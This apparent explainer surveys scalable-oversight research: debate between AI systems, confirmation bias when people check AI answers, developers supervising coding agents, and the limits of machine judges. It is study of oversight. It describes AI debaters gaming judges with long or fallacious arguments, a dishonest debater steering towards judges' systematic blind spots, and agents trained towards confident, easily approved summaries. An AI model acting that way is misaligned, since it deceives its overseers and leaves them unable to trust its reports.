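In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker AI decides which is right. Debate mainly eases the limit on search. A debater who thinks two cooks swapped aprons can point the judge to those two, and the judge can ignore the other 27 pairs.

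Debate can also make a three-way error easier to judge. Once a debater names the three changes behind the backup failure, the judge doesn't have to search for them and can check the claim with one short calculation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s basic operations can settle a question, a judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. This theoretical result assumes an ideal debate in which the judge reads those bits correctly.

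In practice, a debater has to find the error and the judge has to be able to check it. In the simple model of a rater who watches four of eight cooks, the rater finds 21% of interaction errors between two cooks. Suppose a debater finds 60% of these errors, the judge confirms 90% of those, and the judge does as well as before on the rest. The hit rate rises to

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 21% = 62%.

With twelve cooks, the unaided rate drops to 9%, but the rate with debate drops only to 58%. With debate, the number of entities matters much less if the debater finds errors equally well in larger scenes. The machine critics tested on long logs did not do so. Debate also doesn't help much if the judge lacks the knowledge needed to check the claim, such as how fast butter melts.

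Experiments with AI judges support both conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges in these pairs approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated its objections without checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that one specific objection may be enough.

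People have benefited from debate too, though modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so these judges would still have rewarded the wrong side in about 42% of debates. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy was about 50%, the same as chance. Combining several debate judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

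Persuasive style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used techniques such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies, which moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training could also select for techniques that sway the judge. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their training, its arguments grew longer until it won almost every time. With a limit of up to 150 words, debate kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic.

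The hardest mistakes to correct are those a judge makes consistently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a form of debate that allows for some of these mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The debater arguing against a claim may therefore change that share of the human answers, and the claim stands only if the argument for it still holds after the changes.

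The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer towards that 1%. In a debate about the kitchen scene, a dishonest debater would have reason to argue about two similar cooks who crossed behind someone, because that is where judges most easily confuse a crossing with a swap. A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong answers without knowing the right ones. The reply was that more time and expertise can give better answers to some questions. For video, researchers can plant errors and test whether raters catch them, but debaters may choose to argue about different errors.

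### Confirmation bias in checking AI answers

A simpler proposal is to give raters an AI assistant. This saves them searching and remembering but can lead them to accept the assistant's conclusions. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people check an answer when an AI has already given one.

In Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, people who could consult a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. The original researchers thought that questioning the model closely had helped, but a reanalysis of the conversations found that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). People did best on these questions when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and the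 pattern recurred when the study was repeated with a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without catching any of the model's errors. For example, suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses 15 of the others correctly, for a score of 55. The model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they will score 40 + 42 = 82, but will also accept all 18 of the model's mistakes among those 60. As the model improves, it will answer more of the 40 correctly too, and the person will add less.

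The message counts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear for questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have helped little there, since people seldom knew the answer themselves.

They then ran an experiment with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could talk to GPT-3.5, and half also saw its arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who also saw both arguments scored 73%, which did not differ reliably from the model's score.

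Participants had far more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. They recorded their initial confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, updated their confidence, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final judgment. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

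| | With research questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds on the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in those log-odds from the start | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the first 67 people, the group with research questions did significantly worse on all three measures, but there was no difference among the other 39. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so after about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than they would have by accepting every answer.

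After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research gave them some information, but it rarely changed their minds. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

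The study used GPT-4, which is an old model, and participants who weren't experts. Everyone saw the model's answer before doing research, so there is no comparison with people who researched first. The researchers tested simple forms of help and don't claim that stronger methods would fail.

The same mistake would be easy to make in a crowded scene. Suppose a critic approves the kitchen clip, but a rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the critic misjudged the relationship between two of the eight cooks. The rater checks seven of the 28 pairs and finds nothing wrong. If every pair was equally likely to contain the error and the rater's checks are perfect, the chance should fall only to 20%, because 21 pairs remain unchecked. A rater who overlooks those pairs will feel more reassured than they should.

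### Supervising several agents

People who supervise AI agents at work have more control than raters, because they can shape a task before it begins. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits for an agent, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Many reduced the number of things to check at once by dividing large jobs into small ones that they could test separately, which a video rater can't do.

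The developers rarely watched agents work. Most relied on reviewing the finished code, but found this tiring because they had not written it and there was so much of it. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One developer still read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system.

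Others used four shortcuts, each of which can leave certain errors undetected:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. A plan won't show that one agent later overwrote another's file.
- They accepted code that passed its tests. In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents' code often passed separate tests and then failed together.
- They skimmed the output and summaries, where a mismatch between two distant pieces of code is easy to miss.
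- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, although similar agents can make the same mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the developers gave agents fairly small tasks. The study didn't vary the number of agents, so it can't show at what number review breaks down. It does suggest that fan-out, the number of agents a developer can keep busy, may be larger than the number whose work the developer can check.

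Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human supervision of agents gets worse as people use them. Agents produce more information than people can follow, and repeated requests for approval encourage people to approve without much thought. People who delegate the work also lose practice in the skills they need to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, and people will scrutinise the agents even less.

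Much of this argument draws on older research into automation and on people's own reports. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so its support for the argument isn't fully independent.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That is plausible, but settling it would require evidence on how experienced supervisors perform over several years.

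The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper agrees that these help, but says that tired people may not read them and that explanations can be wrong, so it also recommends breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. It proposes that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's, which might reduce confirmation bias. It also suggests that employers plant known errors in an agent's work and treat missed ones as a sign that the supervisor needs rest or training.

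The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee it if people prefer outputs that make them less careful.

### When machines do the judging

There is a strong case that human limits will matter less for some errors. A program can compare 64 pairs of cooks as thoroughly as it compares four. By July 2026 the best model recognised AI-made portraits more accurately than young adults did, and in Jain and colleagues' experiments the AI fact-checker beat the raters' majority vote on the full set of sentences. When a joint test can establish whether two agents' code works together, the result doesn't depend on human attention.

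But developers usually test a machine judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, as Tian and colleagues did with their method for finding swaps. If people miss an error when they label the test set, a machine that finds it will appear wrong.

Suppose 30 of 100 clips contain a swap, and the people who label them notice six. A perfect detector would flag all 30 and match the labels on 76 clips, while a detector that never flags anything would match them on 94. A team that chose the detector with the most matches would therefore pick the one that never detects a swap.

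Careful expert labels reduce this problem, but they are expensive. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts marking the errors. They tested whether models reached the right verdict and whether they found the same errors as the experts. One set consists of arguments whose verdict on a program is correct but which misidentify its errors. The experts considered only 222 of the 319 medical samples reliable enough to use.

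Adding more machine judges may not help. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. If m judges each have an error rate e, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

e(1 − e)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

With three independent judges, the variance falls to a third of its value for one judge. If the correlation between judges is 0.8, it falls only to 87% of the one-judge value.

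Teams can rely less on human labels by planting errors. They can also ask people to recheck the clips where the machine and the labels disagree. In the example above, the perfect machine flags 24 clips that people labelled clean. Checking whether two named cooks swapped aprons in each of those clips is far easier than searching all 100 for any error. Rechecking disagreements still misses errors that neither people nor the machine reported, and teams can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of.
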